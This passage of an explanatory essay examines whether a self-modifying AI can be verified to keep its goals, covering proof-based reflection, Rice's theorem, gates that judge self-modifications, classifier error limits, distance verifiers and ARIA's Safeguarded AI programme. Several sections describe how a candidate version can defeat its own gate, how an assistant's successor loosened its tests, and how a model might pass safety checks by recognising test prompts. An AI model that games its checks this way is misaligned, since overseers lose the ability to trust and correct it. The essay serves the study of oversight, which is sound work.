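Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented part of this in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They obtained the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" by assuming that there is a large cardinal, an infinite size so great that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. The assumption let them build a model of HOL4's logic inside the logic itself. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, they then had to show that statements could keep the same meaning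 inside the model as outside it. Their result does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the logic with the extra assumption is stronger than the logic whose proofs it is used to justify. For model polymorphism itself, they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

Ramana Kumar's team also tried to build a toy agent of this kind in Botworld, a simulated setting where they could check every detail. Kumar told Creighton that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the necessary software and learned what a prototype would require, but they were still well short of having one. In an earlier talk, Kumar (2017) said that proofs about AI were premature because the specifications were still unclear, but that he would want a formal argument for any highly reliable system.

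Another approach is for an agent to assign probabilities instead of proving that its successor is always right. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes how a system can assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or disproved. The method resembles a market in which traders bet on such statements. The prices serve as the system's probabilities, and no trader with realistic computing power can make unlimited profit from them while risking only a limited amount. The system can therefore have reasonable confidence in its own reasoning without treating it as infallible.

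However, logical induction's guarantees apply in the long run. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that its early beliefs can be almost anything. A risk estimate needs a limit on mistakes before the thousandth change, which a guarantee of eventual accuracy does not provide. They also report that an attempt to combine logical induction with the decision theory they wanted did not produce a theorem about tiling.

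They prove some results of their own for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of a theory in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan at the start. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, both plans are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself. The authors find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later version of itself.

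Another of their theorems covers an agent that chooses one action at a time without knowing its later choices. But it needs five assumptions, and two of them are severe:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and cannot cause further self-modifications.
- The agent must value its own future choice as highly as if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

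A seed AI that trains a successor changes its responses to almost everything at once, so the theorem would not apply. The theorem also shows only that the agent would not want to change itself, but the company has to worry about accidental changes too.

A fourth approach puts the trusted reasoning outside the system. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a gate that accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that a small, independent program can check. The change can come from a person, a language model or a search program, none of which has to be trustworthy. In the paper's working example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and those programs can change its rules. The gate accepted a rule that makes a number act as multiplication, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled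 every numerical result, because no proof could show that existing programs would behave as before.

A related project, Reservoir's *climber*, has a language model propose new axioms for a small logic. Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts those that come with a valid proof that they are sound. In a fixed demonstration, adding one set of axioms lets the logic prove that its original version was consistent, which the original version provably could not do. The logic gets stronger at each step, and the support for each step comes from a stronger system outside it. The project page describes the result as a skeleton with a single step.

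This approach restricts a seed AI, which must be unable to change some part of the checking. Amin's gate can be changed, but only if the change passes another gate one level up. Her method also needs a property that someone can state exactly, such as "existing programs give the same results." Nobody knows how to write a comparable property for the goals of a trained neural network.

### Whether the obstacle matters

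Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that the problem may not need a special solution. He reasoned that an AI that shares our values and judges evidence as well as we do can estimate how useful a successor would be in the same way that it estimates anything else. He notes that humans trust their own reasoning, as far as they do, because of its track record rather than an axiom.

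Christiano also thinks that people exaggerate the number of risky changes. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply a system's capability by more than 13, enough to make much of the earlier work obsolete, so developers could group small changes into a few large packages and check those. At the loss rate in the worked example, ten changes would carry a total risk of about 0.001, compared with 0.095 for 1,000. A package of 100 changes would presumably be riskier than any one of them, but Christiano argues that failures in related changes tend to occur together, so the risks do not simply add up. He also expects earlier versions to watch their successors, and thinks that a bug that changes the system's goal while leaving its behaviour nearly intact is much easier to avoid than bugs in general.

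He argues for these claims but offers no measurements. His argument also assumes that the AI already shares our values, which is part of what the company wants to find out. But he is right that the Löbian obstacle does not show that real systems will be unable to keep their goals. It rules out the simplest version of one particularly clear form of assurance. In comments published by Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher explained that the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do.

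### What a finished proof would contribute

A proof that every accepted change preserves the assistant's goals would not change the risk that the goals were specified wrongly or that the assistant failed to acquire them. To estimate the remaining risk that the assistant loses its goals, the company would need to know the chance that the proof does not apply to the real system.

For illustration, let the formal definition of "the same goals" be wrong with probability 0.05, let an assumption about the hardware or surroundings be false with probability 0.03, and let the proof contain a mistake with probability 0.01. If these are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

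1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99) ≈ 0.088.

The effect on the total depends on what happens in those cases.

| Situation | Probability of losing the right goals | Total probability of unfriendliness |
|---|---:|---:|
| No proof | 0.095 | 0.23 |
| Proof; if it fails, the ordinary loss rate applies | 0.008 | 0.15 |
| Proof; if it fails, the goals are certain to be lost | 0.088 | 0.22 |

The last row matters because a seed AI searches through many possible rewrites. If a gap in the definition lets a harmful rewrite score highly, the search may favour it, much as an attacker looks for the weak point in a lock. Christiano doubts this comparison because he sees no equivalent of an attacker in most AI design. If he is right, the middle row is the better guide.

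In either case, the proof helps more in longer runs. Without it, the chance of losing the goals rises to 0.63 after 10,000 changes. With it, the risk stays at or below 0.088, because a mistake in a definition that every proof shares is either present from the start or never present. Yudkowsky argued similarly in a 2005 comment that a very long proof is as reliable as a short one if the axioms are consistent, because its steps do not fail independently. However, new hardware or a new definition would bring new risk.

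The three inputs are guesses, and better ones would be hard to get. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, discuss treating a proof as a guarantee that has some probability of matching reality. They doubt that anyone can estimate that probability well without large amounts of data.

### How a correct-looking proof can fail

Definitions in cryptography have often turned out to be too narrow. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his system only by factoring a very large number, which everyone believed to be hard. MIRI's 2013 article *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* recounts how Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system far more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Rabin's definition of an attack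 had not allowed for this. MIRI expected a formal definition of friendliness to be much harder to get right, because it would have to settle philosophical questions as well as technical ones.

A proof can also rest on a false assumption about hardware. Software proofs commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot explain that a row-hammer attack violates this assumption, because an attacker can alter a cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours, without writing to the cell itself. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer applies to the machine.

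They tell a similar story about seL4, the core of an operating system and one of the best-known pieces of verified software. In November 2012, after three and a half person-years of work, its developers finished proving that it could stop separate programs from passing information to each other. They warned that the proof might miss a leak if someone incorrectly adapted seL4 to a processor with extra storage. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found such a leak on a processor type for which the team had already verified seL4. The software did not clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, and the model used in the proof omitted that state because seL4 never used it.

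Proofs are sometimes wrong. MIRI cites a new kind of digital signature that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a proof of its security. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break, and the error was in a four-page proof. Computer checking makes such mistakes much less likely, but it doesn't show whether a correct theorem is the one people needed. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, spent about a week working out what seL4's main theorem meant.

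Self-modification makes these problems worse. Murray and van Oorschot warn that changing one line of code can invalidate much of a proof, and a seed AI may change far more in every round. People may also have to restrict a system to make a proof possible. The seL4 proof about information flow, for instance, requires them to turn off the usual way devices signal to the processor. If the company relaxed such a restriction to make its assistant more useful, the proof would no longer cover the assistant in use.

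### The case for proving it anyway

A proof can be useful despite these failures. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, explained that its main proof took 7,500 lines of code "out of the equation". Reviewers could stop checking that code against its specification and concentrate on whether the assumptions hold. Attempting a proof can also expose faults before it is finished. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of Gavin Lowe, who used formal methods to find and help fix a security protocol flaw that had gone unnoticed for decades.

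A proof about a small part can also protect a large system. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains that untrusted code cannot interfere with trusted code it is separated from, if the system is set up correctly. The company might use this to protect its reviewers' controls from the assistant, which would help contain the assistant but would not show that it is friendly. MIRI suggested that designers might verify only the top layer of control in an advanced AI.

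In a 2013 article, MIRI goes further and claims that an advanced AI without a proof of correctness will definitely not work. Its examples from cryptography show that proofs can fail, which does not establish that every other method must. The company can do without a proof if it can show through testing and oversight that the loss rate is as low as it needs, at most about one in a million per change.

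## Checking each self-modification before accepting it

A company that cannot prove its assistant will keep its goals can still check every self-modification and refuse the dangerous ones. This gate might be a suite of tests or a second model that scores proposals. A gate is sound if it never accepts a change it should reject, and complete if it never rejects a change it should accept. With a sound gate, the assistant in the running example could not lose its goals through an accepted change. If the gate were also incomplete, the only harm would be slower progress.

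### Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure that always finishes can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Computer scientists call these properties undecidable.

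The theorem doesn't apply to the length of a program's code, because length is not part of the program's behaviour. It does apply to whether an agent ever acts outside its allowed set of actions, an example from *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a version of the assistant will ever disable its reviewers' controls. For any program, we could write a version that runs the program in isolation and then disables the controls. That version would disable the controls exactly when the program stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

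### A candidate that defeats its gate

The gate of a seed AI has to decide whether to replace the current version, p, with a candidate, q. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate can always get this right. They write V(p, q) = 1 if the gate accepts the candidate and V(p, q) = 0 if it rejects it, and they require the gate always to reach a decision. They score each version by a deliberately simple rule:

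J(p) = 1 if p, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1; otherwise J(p) = 0.

For the assistant, an output of 1 could mean that it correctly repaired one particular fault. The candidate q is an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). Here p is a version that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0, and q behaves as follows.

1. Given the input 0, q runs the gate on the pair (p, q). For this it needs a copy of its own code, and a standard result called Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.
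2. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. In that case J(q) = 0 and q is no improvement, so the gate is not sound.
3. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. In that case J(q) = 1 and q is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

The candidate is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. Since the gate must do one or the other, it cannot be both sound and complete. The construction works for any score that depends only on behaviour, provided some program can score higher than another, so it would also work for a score that measured whether a version leaves its reviewers' controls alone.

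Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that exploits its evaluator, as the assistant's successor did when it loosened the tests. They also show that several natural repairs fail.

One repair is to have the gate search a list of proposals and return any one improvement, if the list contains one, instead of judging every candidate. This can fail even if the gate reads the code that generates the list. The generator can put first a candidate that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and fill the rest of the list with copies of the old version. If the search picks the first candidate, that candidate outputs 0, so the search has picked a bad one. If the search picks anything else or reports that it found nothing, the first candidate outputs 1, so the search has missed an improvement.

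A gate that always finishes can't avoid the theorem's limit by tossing coins, even if it is allowed an error rate of up to one third. The tosses would keep any candidate from predicting the decision, but an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate without coins, which the theorem rules out.

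The company could also keep the gate's code secret. The candidate that defeats the gate would still exist, but the assistant would find it harder to construct. This protection tends to weaken over time, because the assistant can learn something about the gate from every acceptance, rejection or leaked comment. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a fixed program, but that is no reason to think the person would judge better.

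### Setting limits on the check

The proof depends on candidates that may run for any length of time. In practice, engineers set a time limit and test a finite number of proposals. The bounded score J_T is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. A gate can run each candidate for T steps and accept one that scores higher than the current version. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes, accepts only candidates that raise the bounded score, and finds such a candidate if the proposals include one. The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem because it has to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it times out and scores 0.

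These guarantees cover only the bounded score. The true score, which has no time limit, can fall while the bounded score rises. Suppose the company tests ten repairs under a time limit, and each new version completes one more repair quickly but gives up on another that earlier versions completed slowly.

| Version | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
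| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five changes, each for a reason that is valid by the gate's own measure, but the assistant ends up solving half as many repairs as it did at the start. This can happen without deception or an adversary. The paper suggests occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer limit, which would reveal the loss. It does not determine how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these longer checks.

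Tests are limited in what they cover as well as in time. A suite of repairs, for example, would miss whatever the assistant does with the company's servers. A gate that is perfect for a bounded score removes errors in measuring that score from the risk estimate, but the company still has to estimate how far the score can differ from what the company cares about.

### What undecidability leaves open

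*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) draws a much stronger conclusion. It uses the argument about the reviewers' controls, with "harms humans" as the forbidden action, to infer that nobody can compute whether a superintelligence will harm people, and that containment is therefore impossible. To connect arbitrary programs with a superintelligence, it assumes that such a machine must be able to simulate any program on any input.

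The argument depends heavily on its definition of containment. A control strategy must stop the machine when it would do harm and let it act otherwise, so it has to be both sound and complete. A strategy that also blocks some harmless actions does not meet this definition, but it could still keep people safe.

The theorem also concerns a single checker that is right about every program. A company assessing one design needs an answer only about that design, and undecidability does not show that this answer is out of reach. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a busy beaver, which is a program that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program its size. Alfonseca and colleagues noted in the same paper that nobody had yet shown whether about 40 programs with only five internal states ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge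 settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. The six-state cases are still open, so questions about particular programs can also be extremely hard, but the difficulty depends on the program, and people can choose which programs to build.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, challenged the use of Rice's theorem. He separately formalized what it means for a machine to have a trait such as being moral or contained, and found that the theorem does not in general settle whether people can decide that an arbitrary machine has such a trait. Some traits may be undecidable, but showing this would require a separate argument for each one.

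Melo and colleagues accept that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary AI, but argue that designers can build an unlimited number of safe systems by starting with components they have proved safe and combining them only by operations that preserve safety. They also want every system to be certain to stop. An ordinary neural network always stops because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so in principle someone could run it on every possible input and use a function to judge the outputs. This is impractical because even an input of 125 characters contains 1,000 bits, which gives about 10³⁰¹ possibilities.

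They therefore suggest running the judging function alongside the network and replacing any output it disapproves of with a harmless one. This method filters actions without having to predict them, but someone must still write the judging function, which brings back the problem of specification. An agent also runs its network in a loop, and a series of individually acceptable outputs can still add up to something harmful. The preprint of the same paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that such loops can remove the guarantee that the system will halt, and proposes a counter that forces the whole system to halt after a set number of steps. The company's limit of 1,000 accepted changes would partly serve this purpose. The preprint makes clear that a system that always halts is not necessarily aligned. A computation could determine whether it is,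 but might take far too long to carry out.

Dropping completeness is more practical. A gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. A better one requires a proof of each improvement, as the Gödel machine does, and is sound if its axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. Confirming an improvement requires showing that the old version fails, which sometimes means showing that it runs forever. No finite observation can establish that, and no fixed set of axioms can prove it in every case. The company can tolerate missed improvements, but it still lacks a precise statement of the property to prove.

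### When the gate makes mistakes

Most gates in use today are classifiers that accept or reject a change based on evidence about it, with some chance of error. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) calculates how these errors accumulate. The paper and its companion, which contains most of the experiments, are single-author preprints from March 2026. The paper uses standard mathematical tools and readers can check its main results by hand, but the experiments deserve more caution.

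A gate's false acceptance rate, δ, is the probability that it accepts an unsafe change. Its true positive rate, TPR, is the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens asks for a gate whose δ values have a finite sum over an endless run, which limits the total risk, and whose TPR values have an infinite sum, so that the system never stops accepting safe changes.

To see why these demands conflict, suppose that the gate sees a summary of each change, such as its test scores. Let A be the set of summaries that the gate accepts, and let R be the number of times likelier a given summary is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. The true positive rate is the integral of R over A, weighted by the distribution of unsafe changes, P⁻. For any α greater than 1, Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the integral of a product, gives

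TPR = ∫_A R dP⁻ ≤ (∫ R^α dP⁻)^(1/α) · δ^(1 − 1/α).

With C for the first factor and β for 1 − 1/α, this becomes

TPR ≤ C·δ^β.

C is larger when the gate's summaries of safe and unsafe changes differ more, and β lies between 0 and 1. If the summary is a single score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width with centres one standard deviation apart, one valid choice is C ≈ 2.7 and β = 2/3. A gate that accepts one in a million unsafe changes can then accept at most 2.7 in ten thousand safe changes.

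Over an endless run, δ has to shrink for its sum to stay finite. If δ shrinks as 1/n² for the nth proposal, the limit on TPR shrinks as 1/n^(4/3), and those limits add up to less than 10. The gate would therefore be expected to accept fewer than ten proposals in total, even if every proposal were safe. Scrivens proves that the sum of TPR is finite whenever δ falls at least as fast as c/n^p, for some constant c and some p greater than 1, as long as C is finite for a large enough α.

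The impossibility has several exceptions, most of which Scrivens lists:

- If δ falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), its sum can be finite while the sum of TPR is infinite.
- If safe and unsafe changes never produce the same summary, a gate can separate them perfectly.
- If the parameters can take only certain discrete values, the theorem may not apply.
- If designers restrict the system in advance to a set of changes they have already verified, the overlap may disappear.
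- If the run is short and the tolerable risk generous, a classifier may accept enough safe changes to be useful.

The theorem is narrower than the claim that "any" classifier must fail, because its overlap condition depends on the information the gate receives. A safe change and an unsafe one may have identical test scores, and then no rule based on those scores can distinguish them. But if safety depends only on a system's parameters, no single set of parameters is both safe and unsafe, so there is no overlap for a gate that receives all the parameters, and the theorem does not apply to it. Such a gate may still fail because nobody knows how to determine safety from billions of numbers.

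The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tests eighteen classifiers on a network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All of them fail Scrivens's two conditions. One gate accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, so it was barely better than chance. Another, which Scrivens retrained during the run, accepted nothing after the 42nd step. These are poor gates, but failing the conditions proves little by itself. Any gate with a constant error rate fails them, because a constant added up forever grows without limit.

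### How many safe changes a classifier can accept

No company runs its system forever, so Scrivens's result for finite runs is more useful. Let N be the number of proposals and B the risk budget, the sum of δ over the run. The best policy is to spread the budget evenly, which gives each proposal a false acceptance rate of B/N. The expected number of safe changes that a classifier can accept is then at most

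N·TPR(B/N),

where TPR(δ) now means the highest true positive rate that any gate can reach at that δ. For bell curves with separation s, it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + s), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre. For one million proposals, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Each proposal may have a false acceptance rate of one in a million.
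2. To achieve that, the gate must demand a score 4.75 standard deviations above the average for unsafe changes.
3. The average for safe changes is one standard deviation higher, so the same threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above it. About 87 safe changes in a million reach that score.

A classifier can therefore accept about 87 safe changes. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that verifies safety instead of estimating it.

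A budget of 1 allows considerable risk. If all the proposals were unsafe, the gate would accept one on average, and the chance of accepting at least one would be 0.63. The figure of 87 assumes that all the proposals are safe. If only half were safe, the limit would be about 44 safe changes, and the gate would also accept an average of 0.5 unsafe ones.

The next table uses the company's scale of 1,000 proposals. Its third column gives the chance of accepting at least one unsafe change if every proposal were unsafe.

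| Budget | Separation | Worst-case risk | Most safe changes accepted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.095 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.095 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.095 | 611 |

With a budget of 0.1 and a separation of 1, the assistant could make about three safe changes in the whole run. With the company's tolerance of 1 in 1,000 as the budget, it would probably make none. Scrivens measured separations from 0.059 to 0.091 on three simulated control tasks. At 0.09, near the top of that range, the gate does little better than accepting one proposal in 10,000 at random, which would let through an average of 0.1 safe changes over the run.

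The last rows, however, show that a classifier could accept most safe changes at a separation of 4. Better tests can raise the separation, because it depends on the evidence the gate uses as well as on the changes. The ceiling therefore shows how good the company's tests must be, not that such tests are impossible.

The worst case is also too pessimistic if most proposals are harmless. To fill in the worked example from earlier, the company needs the share of unsafe changes among those it accepts. If a fraction q of proposals is unsafe, this is

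loss rate = qδ / (qδ + (1 − q)·TPR).

In an experiment with synthetic data and a separation of 2, Scrivens's best classifier had a δ of 0.185 and a TPR of 0.864. If 1 in 100 of the assistant's proposals would damage its goals, the gate would lower the loss rate from 0.01 to about 0.0022 per accepted change. Over 1,000 accepted changes, the chance of losing the right goals would still be about 0.89. To lower the loss rate to one in a million per accepted change with the same TPR, the company would need a δ of about 0.00009, which requires a separation of nearly 5.

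Combining tests is one way to increase separation. If their errors are independent, separation grows with the square root of the number of tests, so 24 tests with a separation of 1 each have a joint separation of about 4.9. The joint separation could be hardly better than that of a single test if the tests share a blind spot.

### Accepting only small changes

The verifier that Scrivens compares with classifiers measures how far a new version's parameters are from those of a version that has passed a full safety check by a margin m. It also uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how much the system's behaviour can change per unit of change in its parameters. Any new version within a distance of m/L of the checked version is also safe, because its behaviour cannot have changed enough to use up the margin.

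In the robot experiment, the checked controller stayed at least 0.326 units from every obstacle in 100 test journeys. Scrivens estimated that a one-unit change in the parameters could shift the robot's path by at most 44.57 units. The gate therefore accepted any change smaller than 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073. All 500 proposals in the main trial passed, and none led to a collision.

Those proposals were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had to judge. The distance gate accepted no changes of the larger size, and Scrivens puts its acceptance rate for them below one in a million. The 500,000 in the headline comparison assumes that the verifier accepts half of a million very small changes. If it received a million of the larger ones, it would accept fewer than one on average, against a ceiling of 87 for a classifier with a separation of 1. Scrivens counts every safe change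 as useful, so 500,000 tiny steps in random directions would score higher than a few large improvements.

All the accepted versions also stay close to the one that passed the full check. To go further, the system must stop at the edge of the permitted region, run the full check on the version it has reached, and draw a new region around it. On a simulated robot arm, ten rounds of this improved the average reward from −11.9 to −8.7 in the run described in detail, with no false acceptances. After Scrivens added obstacles, the margin in one run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten rounds, which left almost no room for further change. In one of the five runs, the gate wrongly accepted 6 of 400 changes, which a sound gate would never do. The chaining procedure estimates L from samples, and an estimate that is too low makes the permitted region too large.

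For networks of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculates L analytically rather than by sampling. For language models, the values of L used in the main tests are again estimates. Scrivens tested GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, by adding 147,456 adjustable parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. All 50 of the altered models sampled inside the permitted region were safe, and the paper reports a true positive rate of 0.352 with no false acceptances. Both claims are conditional on the estimate of L, which comes from 100 random probes and a fivefold allowance for error.

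The rate of 0.352 is a poor guide to how the gate would perform in use, because it depends on how many models Scrivens sampled inside the region. He found 50 safe models inside and 92 among the 100 he sampled outside, and 0.352 is 50 divided by the total of 142. If he had sampled twice as many inside, the rate would have been about 0.52. He also capped the region's radius at 2.53, although the formula, which divides the margin by the constant, gives about 97.

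Larger models can change very little before they need a new check. Under a formula that gives a provable limit, a model of about seven billion parameters could take roughly two ordinary training steps. A seed AI that trains a whole successor would exceed the limit immediately, so the gate would reject the successor.

### What counted as safe

In these experiments, "safe" had a narrow meaning that differed between systems. For the first robot, it meant avoiding collisions on a fixed set of journeys. For three other simulated machines, it meant keeping the average reward, a measure of competence, above a threshold. For GPT-2, it meant keeping perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below twice its level after training, so a version that wrote fluent instructions for fraud could still have counted as safe.

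The test closest to measuring safety in the ordinary sense used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Scrivens trained it for 200 steps and, whenever a step left the permitted region, ran a full check of ten prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model passed all 42 checks. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and was still failing at the end. The distance gate accepted about three quarters of the steps in both runs. Scrivens takes this as evidence that the mechanism works with any definition of safety, but it is equally evidence that the mechanism provides no more safety than the check at the centre of each region.

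None of these checks measures the model's goals. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test prompts would pass, and the gate would then certify every model close to it. A distance gate could therefore limit how quickly a checked property decays in the assistant, but the company would still need another way to find out whether the first version had the right goals.

The main calculations for classifiers also assume that proposals keep coming from the same distribution, but a seed AI changes the process that produces them. If it learns from past decisions, its unsafe proposals may come to resemble the changes the gate accepts. The separation then falls and δ rises, so the rates the company measured at the start are no longer accurate.

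## Bounding the probability of harm with a world model

A test score or a distance from a checked version is weak evidence of what the assistant will do to the company's servers and staff. To estimate that, the company needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the assistant's actions affect its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model with a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The paper calls a system with such a guarantee "guaranteed safe".

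The approach does not require understanding the system's inner workings, so it could apply to a trained neural network whose goals nobody can read from its parameters.

### One small system, start to finish

Suppose a company uses a small neural network to control the cooling in its server room. Every minute, the network reads the temperature in whole degrees and the electricity price on a scale from 1 to 100, then decides whether to run the cooling. All the numbers in this example are invented.

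Under the safety specification, the probability that the room gets hotter than 35 degrees at any point in a day must be below 1 in 100,000.

The world model assumes that the room starts the day at 31 degrees or less and that the servers add 0, 1 or 2 degrees each minute. It also assumes that the cooling fails in any given minute with probability 0.001, independently of other minutes, and otherwise removes 6 degrees. The model gives no probabilities for the heat from the servers, so the verifier has to allow for the worst case. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle this kind of ignorance, known as Knightian uncertainty, as well as ordinary probabilities.

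The verifier works as follows.

1. It runs the network on all 600 combinations of a price and a temperature from 30 to 35, and confirms that the network always turns the cooling on.
2. From 29 degrees or less, the room can reach at most 31 in one minute, whatever the network does.
3. From 30 to 35 degrees, one minute of working cooling brings the room to 31 or less, because 35 + 2 − 6 = 31.
4. The room can therefore pass 35 only if the cooling fails for three minutes in a row, taking it from 31 to 33, 35 and 37.
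5. A day contains 1,438 runs of three consecutive minutes, so the probability is at most 1,438 × 0.001³, or about 1.4 in a million.

The network meets the specification, and anyone can check the argument. But if a failed cooling unit stays broken for the rest of the day, the limit becomes 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 0.76.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million per minute, the chance that the cooling model goes wrong during a day could be as high as 0.0014. That is about 1,000 times the limit the verifier calculated and far too high for the specification. Over the assistant's 1,000 changes, the same ε per change would add up to the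 company's whole tolerance for risk.

### Stronger and weaker versions

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | Requirements that hold in every possible world, with no model needed |
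| Safety specification | Judges' general impressions | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A complete account of what people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated search with a known limit on what it has missed | A proved limit on failure, with a proof short enough to read |

The cooling controller has a hand-written model and a short proof. Engineers already do similar work for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write an accurate enough model of an economy or an ecosystem by hand. They suggest that language models could write such models as programs that experts can read, or that a learning system could assign probabilities to many possible models.

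Human behaviour is particularly hard to model, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be something like a general AI. The proposed solution is to list things each person might do and have the verifier check every one. This makes the model easier to trust but the guarantee harder to obtain. For example, if the company's model allows its reviewers to approve anything, the verifier cannot assume that they will catch a bad change.

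The specification is also difficult to write. Designers often replace a vague idea such as harm with something they can measure, but a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The company could instead forbid the assistant from doing anything the assistant believes is harmful, but the company would then need a reliable way to find out what the assistant believes. Forbidding the assistant from affecting anything outside a closed environment would be more cautious and easier to specify, but it would rule out much of the assistant's work.

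### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop these ideas. David Dalrymple led it at first. Dalrymple (2023) conceded in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that formally verifying a fully general AI might be impossible, but thought people could probably still use such an AI to write specifications and then find solutions that a verifier could certify.

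The programme began in mid-2024 with three parts. Theorists would create languages for world models, specifications and proofs, a machine-learning team would train AI to use them, and applied teams would try the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages. Nine teams took on the applied work in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a system that requires a guarantee before allowing an action.

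In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. Nora Ammann later replaced him as director, and he became an adviser. Her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million into tools for AI-assisted proof. She adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

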